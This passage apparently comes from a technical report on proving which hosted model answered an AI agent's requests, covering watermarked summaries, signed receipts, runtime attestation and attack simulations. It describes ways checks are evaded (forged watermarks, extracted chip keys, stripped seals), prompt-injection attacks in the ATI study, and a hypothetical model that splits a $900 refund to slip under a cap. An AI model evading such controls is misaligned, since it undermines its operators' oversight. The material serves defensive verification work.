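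The auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of tokens for each enrolled model, about 30% of its vocabulary, with limited overlap between the sets. It then trains a small add-on for each model that makes the summary use tokens from that model's set slightly more often. To check a summary, the auditor counts how many of its tokens belong to the claimed model's set and calculates

Z = (C − μ) / σ

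where C is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. If Z is too low, the summary probably didn't come from the claimed model.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, SUMMARK detected on average 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming tasks. Answer quality hardly changed. But the main experiments used four models with at most 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading hosted models. Translating a summary into another language and back cut average detection on mathematics from 99.9% to 79%. In the worst case, 63% of forgeries from a substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries were accepted.

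The more basic limit is that the mark is in the summary, not the answer. A provider could have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. The summary would pass, but the shop would still receive refund decisions from the wrong model. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the link between the two to other mechanisms. A provider also has to let the auditor prepare each model and run the add-on in production, so SUMMARK suits a contract or a regulator's inspection better than a customer who suspects a reseller.

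### A signed test result with an expiry date

Zhang and colleagues noticed that some resellers had put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages. A badge like that is hard to check. An independent auditor could instead publish a result as an in-toto statement, the format that the refund agent's build record uses. Here is an example with an invented predicate type and invented figures:

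```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto-statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "answers-november.jsonl", "digest": { "sha256": "5e92..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "hosted-model-test/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "model": "modelco/large",
    "endpoint": "ModelCo API, European region",
    "testedFrom": "2026-11-10T08:00:00Z",
    "testedUntil": "2026-11-10T20:00:00Z",
    "method": "MMD permutation test, 25 prompts, 10 answers each",
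    "reference": {
      "name": "answers-march.jsonl", "digest": { "sha256": "c47b..." }
    },
    "falseAlarmRate": 0.01,
    "power": {
      "all answers from modelco/small": 0.95,
      "10% of answers from modelco/small": 0.02
    },
    "result": "no difference detected",
    "expiresOn": "2026-12-10T00:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The subject is the file of answers the auditor collected, and the model appears only by name, as it does in the build record. A second auditor who had both answer files could check the first one's calculation by rerunning it. That wouldn't prove the answers came from ModelCo, since the first auditor could have made them up.

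The `power` field matters because a weak test passes nearly everything. The auditor can estimate power by mixing answers from `modelco/small` into the sample and counting how often the test detects the substitution. In this example, the test would almost certainly detect a complete switch to the smaller model but would almost always miss a 10% diversion. A shop that saw only "no difference detected" wouldn't know that the test could miss the smaller diversion.

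The expiry date limits how long anyone relies on the result, and an auditor can use published rates of change to help choose that date. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, about 7% of endpoints would change within 30 days and 19% within 90. In their later monitoring, 15% changed within 23 days. These samples are mostly open-weights models on many hosts, so the rates may not apply to ModelCo. A shop could accept a 30-day-old result for an agent that drafts emails but require a same-day result for an agent that pays refunds.

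Expiry doesn't protect the shop during those 30 days, because ModelCo could replace the model an hour after the test. The auditor could run a short daily check and withdraw the result if it found a change. The shop's software would then have to look for a withdrawal as well as check the date.

If the shop trusts the auditor, the signed result is good evidence that a test of stated power, run on 10 November through this account and in this region, found no difference from the March answers. It is not evidence that the model is the one ModelCo advertises, that other customers got the same service, or that the model is safe.

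The shop's gate could require both records before it installs or restarts the agent. It would check the build record as before, then look for an unexpired test result for the same model name and endpoint from an auditor on its list. Once the result expired, the gate would refuse the agent until somebody tested the model again, even if the build record was still valid.

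## Responses signed by the model provider

To cover a model that changes from one request to the next, the provider would have to sign a new record for every response. A test result with a 30-day expiry date can't reflect such changes. During Anthropic's routing fault, two requests for Sonnet 4 in the same hour could reach differently configured servers. An agent with a fallback list could get one answer from Fable 5 and the next from Opus 4.8.

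A *receipt* is a signed statement that binds one request, one response and a claimed model name. If ModelCo issued receipts, the shop could store one with each refund decision. When a customer disputed a decision from May, the shop could show an arbitrator what ModelCo had answered. The shop's own log would be weaker evidence because the shop could have edited it. A reseller could also have edited the response, including the model name, before it reached the shop. Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) that resellers control the model name field.

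### Request and output commitments in AEX

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes receipts that a provider could add to an existing API. The client includes an `attestation` field in its request, and the provider's response includes a signed `attestation` containing a digest of the request and a digest of the output, which Guan calls commitments. The rest of the response is unchanged, so existing programs keep working.

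Before hashing, the software puts the JSON data into a canonical form with a fixed field order, spacing and number format. A reseller can therefore reformat a response without invalidating the receipt. The request commitment is

request commitment = SHA-256(label ‖ binding mode, selected fields, nonce)

where ‖ joins two pieces of data. The label stops anyone from passing off a digest made for one purpose as a digest made for another. The nonce is an optional random value that the client chooses. Without it, someone who saw the commitment could work out a short request by hashing likely guesses.

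Some intermediaries add harmless fields, such as tracking numbers, so the client also decides which fields to bind. It can bind the whole request, all but certain fields, or only the fields on a list. With a list, the commitment also records which of the listed fields were absent. For example, if the refund agent lists `model`, `messages`, `tools` and a field for fallback models, but leaves the last one out of its request, a reseller can't add a fallback model without changing the commitment.

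AEX has no separate field for the model's name. The receipt covers the name only because APIs in OpenAI's format already have a `model` field in the request and the response. A client that left `model` off its list would get a valid receipt even if a reseller had changed the name in the request.

For a response that arrives all at once, the output commitment is the digest of the whole response without its `attestation` field. Many agents instead receive the response as a stream of small chunks while the model is still writing, so AEX builds up the commitment chunk by chunk:

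Hᵢ = SHA-256(label ‖ i ‖ Cᵢ)

chain₀ = SHA-256(label ‖ r ‖ e)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the canonical form of chunk i, r is the request commitment, and e is the commitment to the request that the provider actually ran. If nobody changed the request, e equals r. After the last chunk, n, the provider signs chainₙ as the output commitment.

Suppose the model streams "Refund", " not" and " approved". If a reseller deletes the middle chunk, the shop receives "Refund approved", but the chain the shop's software computes from the two remaining chunks won't match the signed value. The chain would also differ if the reseller reordered the chunks or attached them to another request.

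The provider can sign checkpoints while it streams a response, so the client can verify what it has received so far. An agent still shouldn't pay a refund based on a checkpoint alone, because the rest of the response might add a condition.

### Intermediaries that rewrite requests

An intermediary may have good reasons to add a safety instruction to the request, remove personal data from the answer, or combine a stream into one response. In AEX, an intermediary that rewrites a request signs a receipt containing its name and the commitments before and after the change. These receipts must form an unbroken chain from r to e. When intermediaries rewrite an answer, the provider signs the original output and each intermediary signs its own change.

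The shop has to decide which of these signers to trust. It can see which reseller changed the request and under what policy label, such as "add-safety-prompt", but it can't read the added text from a digest. A trusted reseller could turn a refusal into an approval and sign a valid receipt for the change. Guan states that the receipts don't show whether a change was correct or reasonable.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) proposes running the gateway in trusted hardware to reduce reliance on the reseller's staff. The gateway signs a record of which provider and model it called, but its protection does not cover what the provider then runs.

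Guan built a prototype of AEX with a gateway that verifies receipts, two proxies that can rewrite traffic and a simulated provider, all on one machine. The prototype passed all 60 automated tests, which included altered requests, tampered responses and streams that ended early. Guan also timed 100 successful exchanges in five scenarios, and the median verification time in each was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. These results are good evidence that the protocol can work and that checking a receipt takes little time. They don't show how the protocol would perform at a real provider, because the simulator returned predetermined answers instead of running a language model.

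### The AIRP seal

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes receipts modelled on e-mail authentication. AIRP stands for Accountable Inference Reputation Protocol, and its receipts are called seals. For one of the refund agent's decisions, ModelCo would sign text like this, shown here with shortened values:

```
airp-seal/v1
register-entry:modelco.entry
selector:key-3
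alg:ed25519
model:modelco/large-2026-03
provider:modelco.example
exchange-id:q7Zt...
request-digest:sha-256=Xb31...
signed-at:2026-05-03T10:22:41Z
content-length:412

(the 412 bytes of the response)
```

The `selector` identifies which ModelCo key made the signature, and `alg` is the signature algorithm. The client checks `alg` against the key but never uses it to choose the algorithm, because an attacker could otherwise pick a weaker one.

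The client creates the `exchange-id` from at least 128 random bits and never reuses it. ModelCo copies it into the seal. If ModelCo chose the identifier, a reseller could send the shop an old response with its original seal, and the shop couldn't tell that it belonged to an earlier request.

The identifier alone wouldn't stop a reseller from sending ModelCo a different question under the same identifier and passing back the sealed answer. ModelCo therefore also signs a digest of the request it received, and the client compares that digest with one of the request it sent. A mismatch produces only a warning, because many intermediaries openly add instructions or tools.

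This warning could become too common to be useful, because a reseller that only shortened `modelco/large` to `large` before forwarding the request would trigger it every time. But it could help explain unexpectedly high token counts. Wu and colleagues tested 20 resellers and found that five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. They couldn't tell whether the resellers had added hidden text or only reported a higher number. A request digest would at least have shown whether the request had changed.

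A streamed response has two seals. The seal at the start covers everything except the content, so the client can reject an unregistered model before displaying any of its output. The seal at the end also covers the content. If the final seal never arrives, the client reports an incomplete exchange, though the cause may only be a dropped connection.

### The register and the sealing policy

To check a seal, the shop needs to know which keys belong to ModelCo. Flores proposes a *serving register*, a document that an organization called a registrar signs and publishes. Each provider's entry lists its keys, the addresses authorized to serve its models, the models it may sign for, and its sealing policy. The policy is `all` if the provider promises to seal every response, and `none` if it makes no such promise.

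ModelCo also publishes a domain name system (DNS) record under its own domain. The record contains the location of the register, the sealing policy and a digest of ModelCo's keys. Attackers would need both the registrar's signing key and control of ModelCo's domain to substitute their own keys. The client must look up the intended provider, not the one named in the seal, because a seal from another registered company would also have a valid signature.

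The design adapts three established e-mail standards:

| E-mail standard | Counterpart in AIRP | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM, a signature from the sender's domain | Seal | Ties the content to a key of the named party |
| SPF, a list of servers that may send mail for a domain | Authorised addresses in the register | Shows who may act for the provider |
| DMARC, a published policy for mail that fails these checks | Sealing policy | Tells the client how to treat a missing seal |

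Without the policy, the shop couldn't tell whether a reseller had removed the seal or ModelCo had never made one. If the policy is `all`, the shop's software must not treat an unsealed response as coming from ModelCo. A failed DNS lookup doesn't count as a policy of `none`, because an attacker who can remove seals may also be able to block lookups. The register also has an expiry time, with a recommended limit of one hour. The client can't use an expired copy to attribute a response to ModelCo.

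AIRP is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires on 8 February 2027. Flores intends it to become a standard, but filed a patent disclosure for an earlier version on 3 August 2026, according to the IETF (2026). Companies that want to implement the design may wait to see what that patent covers.

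Flores has published verification software with a mock provider for testing. The software doesn't yet check the seals at the start of streams. No production register or registrar existed in August 2026, and Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses.

Several competing drafts also define receipts. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) covers images and audio as well as text, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) covers models that run in trusted hardware, and *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) defines another format. A provider would have to choose one format or support several.

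### A weight digest in every response

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records, from the training data through the weights and the deployment to each answer. For each answer, the provider would sign digests of the request, the output and the deployed weights, together with the model's name and version, the time and a sequence number.

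If ModelCo moved `modelco/large` to new weights and reported their digest honestly, the shop would see a different digest in the next response. But the digest wouldn't reflect changes outside the weights, and the shop couldn't recompute it.

Sharif's draft doesn't define a canonical form for the signed data, so two programs could produce different bytes from the same fields. The signed data includes a deployment ID and a model version that the draft doesn't list among the response headers, so a verifier would have to get them elsewhere. The draft is dated 31 March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October.

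### Tool calls and reformatted responses

For the refund agent, the most important part of a response is the tool call, such as `issue_refund` with an amount of $40. AEX covers the tool call because its commitment includes every field of the response. An AIRP seal also covers it when the response arrives all at once. For streams, a provider must publish rules for which parts of each chunk count as content, and both sample rules in the draft include only the text shown to the user. Under either rule, a reseller could change $40 to $400 without invalidating the seal. To prevent this, ModelCo would have to publish another rule that includes tool calls.

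The designs also handle reformatting differently. An AIRP seal on an unstreamed response covers its exact bytes, so it fails if a reseller changes the spacing or converts the response to another API's format. Flores accepts this limitation because two verifiers could otherwise extract the content differently and disagree on whether the same seal is valid. AEX allows changes in spacing, but requires a separate receipt when the chunks of a stream are split or merged.

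A signature that covers only part of the response could remain valid after most reformatting. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme called sign-c, in which the provider signs only the fields that determine what the agent does: each tool call's identifier, name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. A small program running alongside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts.

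Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on new-api, a widely used open-source relay, with a gateway that signed in the provider's place. It rejected every altered response and none of 694 genuine ones. By contrast, a signature over the exact bytes failed when a relay reordered the fields of a genuine response. Signing, encryption and checking with sign-c added about 3 milliseconds to a call that typically took almost 18 seconds. However, sign-c still lets a reseller change the text, including the explanation a customer reads.

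### Four ways to mislead the shop

Suppose the shop buys access to `modelco/large` through a reseller, and ModelCo signs every response. The shop doesn't accept the reseller's own signature in place of ModelCo's. AEX and AIRP would then give these results:

| What happens | AEX | AIRP |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller calls `modelco/small` instead | Request doesn't match, if the client bound `model` | Seal contains the smaller model's name; request digest differs |
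| The reseller removes the receipt | Detected if the client insists on a receipt | Detected if ModelCo's policy is `all` |
| ModelCo points `modelco/large` at new weights | Receipt valid; change visible only if the response has a snapshot name | Seal valid; change visible only if the seal has a snapshot name |
| ModelCo runs the smaller model but signs the larger one's name | Receipt valid | Seal valid |

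Flores argues that a reseller that swaps the model has only three options. It can send no seal, which the shop will notice if the policy is `all`. It can try to forge one, but that requires ModelCo's private key. Or it can pass on the genuine seal for `modelco/small`, which contains the wrong model name. For this reason, AIRP accepts seals that arrive through an unlisted reseller and reports them as relayed.

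Under the draft, the client checks that ModelCo is registered to serve the model named in the seal, but not that this is the model the client requested. A seal naming `modelco/small` would pass that check, and the altered request would produce only a warning. The shop's client should therefore also reject a seal that names any model other than the one it requested.

An AEX client can detect a missing receipt by marking it as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error. A dishonest reseller could delete this instruction before forwarding the request, so the shop's own software must record that it asked for a receipt. Unlike AIRP, AEX has no published policy where a new customer could learn whether ModelCo signs everything. With sign-c, the user installs the provider's key and policy in advance. None of these designs can make a reseller deliver the receipt,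 so the agent may have to stop if it doesn't arrive.

If ModelCo signs the alias `modelco/large`, the shop can't tell from its receipts when ModelCo points the alias at a new version. If ModelCo signs a snapshot name, as in the sample seal, the name might change from `modelco/large-2026-03` to `modelco/large-2026-08` in the first response after the switch. The shop could then stop paying refunds until it had tested the new version. Flores recommends snapshot names but doesn't require them.

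ModelCo can still sign a receipt that names the wrong model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about the identity of a deployed model among the threats that companies running models can pose. But a signed receipt makes the claim harder for ModelCo to deny later. If a former employee revealed that ModelCo had used the smaller model all summer, every customer with receipts from that summer would hold signed evidence of what ModelCo had claimed.

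Receipts would also strengthen outside tests, because an auditor couldn't invent answers that came with ModelCo's signature. A second auditor could check the signatures and rerun the statistics. If the answers didn't fit the model named in the receipts, ModelCo would have to explain the difference.

### Publishing receipts in a log

ModelCo could submit a digest of each receipt to an append-only log like the one Sigstore uses for software signatures. The shop would then accept a response only with proof that its receipt was in the log, so ModelCo couldn't give the shop one version of events and keep another for a later dispute.

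Customers or auditors can use a log to find conflicts by comparing the receipts behind its entries. ModelCo might sign two receipts that give different answers for the same exchange, or report one weight digest to an auditor and another to the shop under the same snapshot name. Each signature would be valid, but the mismatch would show that something was wrong.

Missing receipts are harder to detect, because the log has no entry for a receipt that ModelCo never made. Sequence numbers like those in Sharif's draft would let a monitor with access to all the receipts tell when one was missing. A single shop couldn't tell from its own receipts, because other customers' responses also leave gaps in the numbers it sees. The Crovia Seal's separate hash chain for each issuer could serve a similar purpose to sequence numbers.

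The log lets people compare ModelCo's statements with one another but not with what its machines ran, so it would not reveal a false statement that ModelCo makes every time. Suppose ModelCo runs `modelco/small` for a year, but every receipt it signs names `modelco/large` and gives the larger model's weight digest. Every receipt would be in the log, the sequence numbers would have no gaps, and no two receipts would disagree.

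Flores suggests a public log for a different document, the register, but leaves it to future work. If ModelCo declares a signing key compromised, every seal made with that key becomes invalid, including old ones, since a thief could backdate forged seals. ModelCo could therefore disown an embarrassing seal by falsely declaring the key compromised. Outsiders can't tell whether such a declaration is true, so Flores advises customers to keep their original verdict and the version of the register they used to reach it. The log would show when ModelCo made the declaration, and customers could judge whether the timing was suspicious.

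### Signatures that providers already attach

Some API responses already contain signatures, but these serve another purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their models' full reasoning secret. Many of their APIs don't store the conversation between requests, so the client has to return the reasoning for the model to continue from it. The provider therefore sends it encrypted.

According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, Claude's full reasoning is encrypted in a field called `signature`, and when the client sends it back, the API checks that Claude produced it. In the Claude 4 models that Anthropic's *Extended thinking* covers, the readable text beside this field is a summary. McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic holds the key and the user's machine never receives it.

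Google attaches a similar *thought signature* to text or tool calls, and its *Thought signatures* tells developers to return the signature unchanged. Gemini 3 models return an error if a request lacks a required signature, according to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*. According to Google's documentation, when the model makes several tool calls at once, only the first has a signature, and the API checks only signatures from the current turn.

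The shop can't verify these signatures itself. It can only send them back and see whether the API accepts them, and the API may reject even a genuine one. On 23 January 2026, Claude's API rejected signatures from some earlier responses when customers moved conversations between Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix the platforms until engineers had fixed the problem.

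The official API's acceptance of an encrypted block is also weak evidence of which model answered. In Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reports that he could neither read nor alter the encrypted blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic. But he could reuse them in other sessions, from other accounts and even with other models, according to a summary of his findings, Summarised Essays' *Let's Talk About Encrypted Reasoning* (2026). If a reseller gave the shop a block that the official API accepted, the shop would learn only that the provider had produced the block at some point, because the reseller could have copied it from another conversation.

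An arbitrator in a refund dispute would need a signature that covers the request, the answer and the model's name, and that anyone could check with a public key. Providers could add one without redesigning their APIs. Luo and colleagues suggest signing tool calls, with the signature in a response header and the key published on the provider's domain. Existing programs could ignore both the header and the key. To serve as a receipt, the signature would have to cover the request, the text and the model's name as well as the tool calls.

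## TRACE and hardware-backed records of the agent's runtime

A receipt from ModelCo would show what the model answered, but not what the agent did next. This matters most when someone other than the shop runs the agent. Suppose the shop pays the builder to run the refund agent on a rented cloud server. The shop can check the build record, but it can't tell whether the builder started that archive or a modified copy. The builder could also edit the agent's log before showing it to anyone.

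TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for signed records of an agent's run. A record covers the environment the software ran in, the rules in force and the tools the agent called. OPAQUE, which sells software for trusted execution environments, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. They introduced it in June 2026, and OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August. The Linux Foundation (2026) counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in ten weeks, but such counts include automated downloads and are weak evidence of use.

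The Linux Foundation's announcement named CoSAI as the host of the technical work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

TRACE builds on two IETF standards. One is RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), an architecture that divides the work of checking a remote machine among three roles. The *attester* is the machine, which produces evidence about its own state. The *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the *relying party* uses the appraisal to decide whether to trust the machine. RATS uses "verifier" narrowly, so a shop that accepts an outside service's appraisal is only a relying party.

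For the refund agent, the process would typically go like this:

1. When the builder's server starts, the chip measures the software that loads into the trusted execution environment.
2. That software creates a key pair and asks the chip for a report. The chip signs the measurement together with a digest of the new public key.
3. The verifier checks the chip's signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.
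4. The verifier issues an *attestation result*. Under IETF's *Attestation Results* (2023), a draft standard, this contains the verifier's appraisal and details such as the attester's identity.
5. The shop reads the result and decides whether to let the agent handle refunds.

The software can then sign records with its private key, and the shop can use the public key in the chip's report to check that the measured software signed them.

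The other standard is EAT, the Entity Attestation Token, which defines a format for the messages. An EAT is a signed set of named statements, or claims, such as the time of issue. A *profile* specifies which claims a particular kind of token contains. The IETF draft *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026) points out that EAT has no claims specific to AI, and proposes a profile with claims about an agent's weights and training data. TRACE is a separate profile for a similar purpose.

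A token's signature covers all its claims equally, whether the chip measured a value or an operator typed it into a settings file, so the shop has to know where each value came from.

### The fields of the example record

AgenTrust, the open-source project that publishes the specification, gives an example record for a payments agent in AgenTrust's *TRACE*. Its main fields are:

| Field | Content in the example | Likely origin of the value |
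|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | AMD platform and a measurement | The chip |
| `policy` | Digest of the rules, their version and the enforcement mode | Software inside the environment |
| `tool_transcript` | Digest of a transcript and a count of three calls | Software inside the environment |
| `build_provenance` | SLSA level 2, a build tool and a digest | An earlier build record |
| `data_class` | "confidential" | Whoever classified the data |
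| `appraisal` | "affirming", with the verifier's address and policy | The RATS verifier |
| `model` | Provider, model name, version and digest of the weights | For a hosted model, somebody outside the environment |

**Runtime.** The measurement is the only value in the table that the chip produces by itself. The example uses AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's administrators can't read it. The field also has an address for reference values, which here points to AMD's service for chip certificates. These help the shop confirm that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. But AMD can't know the correct measurement for the refund agent's software, so the shop has to get it from the builder or compute it from the published software.

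The measurement describes the machine as it was at startup. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* warns that most attestation still checks a machine only at boot, although an attacker can compromise it afterwards. An intruder who altered the agent in memory after boot could leave the measurement unchanged.

The measurement is also only as trustworthy as the chip's signing key. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with a memory device that cost less than $1,000. Someone with an extracted key could sign a report for software that never ran. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the shop still has to trust the cloud company's data centre. Siddique, who is OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that attestation reduces the number of parties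 a customer must trust but doesn't remove them all.

**Policy.** TRACE's reference software shows how the policy digest can get into a record. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and runs in a trusted execution environment. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway checks each call against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.

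Before it accepts calls, the gateway computes a digest of its code, rules and settings and passes it to the chip. On AMD and Intel systems, the chip includes the digest in the signed report. The chip doesn't check the digest, so it would sign a false one too. The digest is credible because the measurement identifies the software that computed it, and outsiders can read that software's code.

A correct policy digest doesn't show that the gateway enforced the rules. In cMCP's "advisory" mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call and lets it through. The software can also run without special hardware, but then it signs its records with no chip report to back them. The shop therefore has to check the enforcement mode and the platform as well as the digest.

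The gateway adds each tool call and the decision on it to a tool transcript, a log in which every entry depends on the one before. By default, it signs one record at the end of each session. Transcript entries contain the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, but not the arguments, so the shop couldn't read the amount of a refund from them.

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if TRACE were generally adopted, people could prove what AI agents "actually did". Siddique, more cautiously, writes that a record currently covers only what happens at the gateway, and that covering the tool server is left for a later phase. If `issue_refund` runs at a payment company, the record can show that the gateway allowed the call, but not that the company paid the right amount. A call that reached the payment company by another route wouldn't appear at all. AgenTrust has an experimental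 sandbox that could block such routes by confining the agent.

**Build provenance.** The SLSA level in the example summarizes a separate build record. The shop should fetch that record and check its signature, since anyone can enter a level of 2 in the field. It also needs evidence that the chip measured the archive listed in the record. In principle, the shop can get this evidence by loading the archive into the same kind of virtual machine and recomputing the measurement.

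**Appraisal.** An "affirming" result means the evidence satisfied the verifier's policy, so its value depends on that policy and on who runs the verifier. Siddique expects the record format to stay open and companies to charge to vouch for records at scale, much as certificate authorities do on the web. He concedes that this would bring back some of the concentration an open format is meant to avoid.

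### A digest of weights held elsewhere

The example's `model` field contains the provider (Anthropic), the model name (`claude-sonnet-4-6`), a version (`20251001`), and a SHA-256 digest of the weights.

These values look like placeholders. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model IDs with the 4.6 generation, and the record's time of issue is 23 June 2025, exactly a year before the date in its log entry. So the example isn't evidence that Anthropic gives customers a digest of Claude's weights.

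Claude's weights never enter the AMD virtual machine, so software there can't hash them. The software could get a digest from a settings file the operator wrote, or from Anthropic in an API response. Either way, the chip's report could at most help show that the measured software had received this value, not that the value was correct.

A hardware-backed digest would have to come from a second trusted execution environment, on the servers that load the weights. The agent's environment could then check the second environment's report and copy the digest from it. The example has one `runtime` field, with one platform and one measurement, and shows no link to a report from Anthropic.

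The same field would be much stronger evidence for an agent that ships its weights. If the builder ran an open-weights model inside the measured environment, software there could hash the files just before loading them. TRACE also supports NVIDIA's H100, a chip that can run large models in a protected mode. OPAQUE has this use in mind too. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's argument that a company with open weights still can't prove that "an approved model ran unmodified".

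This field would look the same whether the measured software computed the digest or an operator typed it in. AgenTrust's description of each field as independently verifiable is therefore too strong for a hosted model's weights. The shop could verify that nobody had altered the digest since the software signed it, but not that the digest belonged to the model that answered.

AgenTrust's description of the example links the `model` field to the SPDX and CycloneDX inventory formats, but doesn't explain who supplies the digest or whether a record for a hosted model may omit it. If the digest is optional, the builder of the refund agent should leave it out and record only the name `modelco/large`. Otherwise, the builder should at least record elsewhere that the digest came from ModelCo.

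AgenTrust's list of the most-used fields in cMCP's records has no model field. The list is only a summary, but the omission would make sense because the gateway handles tool calls, while the agent's requests to its model can take a different route. To observe even the model's name, the environment would have to run the agent itself or carry the agent's requests to the model, as Wang and Tian's proposed gateway does.

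### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a way for one organization to check another's agent without special hardware. The agent's organization writes the approved model, the tool list and a digest of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. With each request, the agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organization compares the report with the token. If the prompt or model has changed, they won't match, even though the agent's key and certificate are unchanged.

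The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of eight organizations. Each had five agents with university jobs such as admissions and financial aid. They devised 14 attacks and tried each with five wordings on five language models, three times per combination, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models then judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped. Some of the results were:

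| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| Tool replaced with a malicious one | 79% | 100% |
| System prompt altered | 27% | 100% |
| Processed transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% |
| Instructions hidden in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The first row shows why an agent's behaviour is a poor guide to its identity. When the researchers swapped in GPT-3.5 Turbo, it did the task, so nothing in the agent's behaviour stopped the attack. By contrast, the models often refused on their own to follow malicious tools or altered prompts.

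Nguyen and Husain measured some of the values behind the overall figures and inferred the others from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also models under test, though the judges agreed on 96% of votes. The checks on a request took about 174 microseconds in total, which is negligible compared with a model call that lasts seconds.

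The simulation behind the 100% result for swapped models didn't test a provider changing the weights behind a hosted model's name. Several of the agents used hosted models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and for those a check on the agent's side can compare only the model's name. This check would catch an operator who switched the refund agent from `modelco/large` to `modelco/small` through an environment variable, a change the build record can't reveal. But if ModelCo put new weights behind `modelco/large`, the names would still match and the check would miss the change.

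Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI relies on an honest host. In the simulation, the check ran in the same process as the agent and involved no signed report. A builder who controlled the server could report the approved prompt while running another. The simulated check also identified a tool by its module and function names, so a malicious version that kept both names would presumably pass. It ran only where a request first entered the group of organizations, not at each agent the request reached afterwards. The simulation results don't come from the package Nguyen and Husain later released.

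They suggest using trusted hardware to deal with dishonest hosts but didn't build it. If measured software inside a trusted execution environment did the comparison, the builder could no longer fake the report without breaking into the environment or extracting the chip's key. TRACE's design would also help with ATI's log. Someone can delete the last entries of that log unnoticed because nothing records how long it should be. cMCP, by contrast, signs the length of its log at the end of a session.

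### The refund agent under a fixed rule

Suppose the builder runs both the refund agent and the gateway in a measured environment. The shop writes a rule that blocks any call to `issue_refund` above $200, and it keeps the digest of that rule. At the start, the software hashes its settings, which include the prompt and the model's name.

If the builder edits the prompt or chooses a different model name, the digest in the next report will differ from the one the shop approved. If the builder weakens the rule, the policy digest will differ. The shop can detect these changes without access to the server.

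If ModelCo replaces the weights, none of these values will change. If the new model then reads the refund policy loosely and tries to pay a customer $900, the gateway will block the call, because the rule depends on the amount and not on the model's reasons. The record doesn't identify the model that made the request, but it can show that the limit was in force, and so how much damage a changed model could do with one call. A model could still split the $900 into five smaller refunds unless the shop also limited the total per order.

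The 30-day limit is harder to enforce this way. A call to `issue_refund` contains an amount but may not contain a delivery date, and if the model supplies the date, it could get it wrong. The gateway would need to get the date from the shop's order system. Otherwise, a $40 refund for a parcel that arrived 31 days ago would go through, and the record would accurately show that the call was allowed.

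The transcripts could also give the shop an early warning. If the gateway normally blocks two refunds a week and then blocks forty, the model may have changed, or perhaps only the customers' complaints have. If the model had started granting small refunds more readily, blocked calls wouldn't increase, but allowed calls to `issue_refund` would. Either increase would be a reason to repeat the March tests before the next routine audit.

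## Proving which weights produced an answer

A TRACE record can't identify ModelCo's weights, because they never enter the agent's measured environment. Better evidence has to come from the machines that load them. ModelCo could run its model in a trusted execution environment of its own and have the hardware attest to the software that hashes the weights. It could also prove mathematically that particular weights produced an answer, or let someone else who holds the weights repeat the calculation.

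### From the chip's key to the answer

In *attested inference*, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, and the client checks that environment's report before relying on an answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a service. The serving program runs on an ordinary processor and sends the heavy arithmetic to a GPU, so both chips need protection. The processor isolates a whole virtual machine from the provider's other software. The GPU protects its own memory and encrypts its traffic with the processor.

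If ModelCo built its service this way, the chain would have four links:

1. As the server starts, the processor measures the core of the operating system and its startup settings. A small program in that core then checks the rest of the disk, including the serving program, against a known digest.
2. The serving program hashes the weight files that it loads.
3. The program creates a key pair, and the chip signs a report that contains the measurement, a digest of the public key and the digest of the weights.
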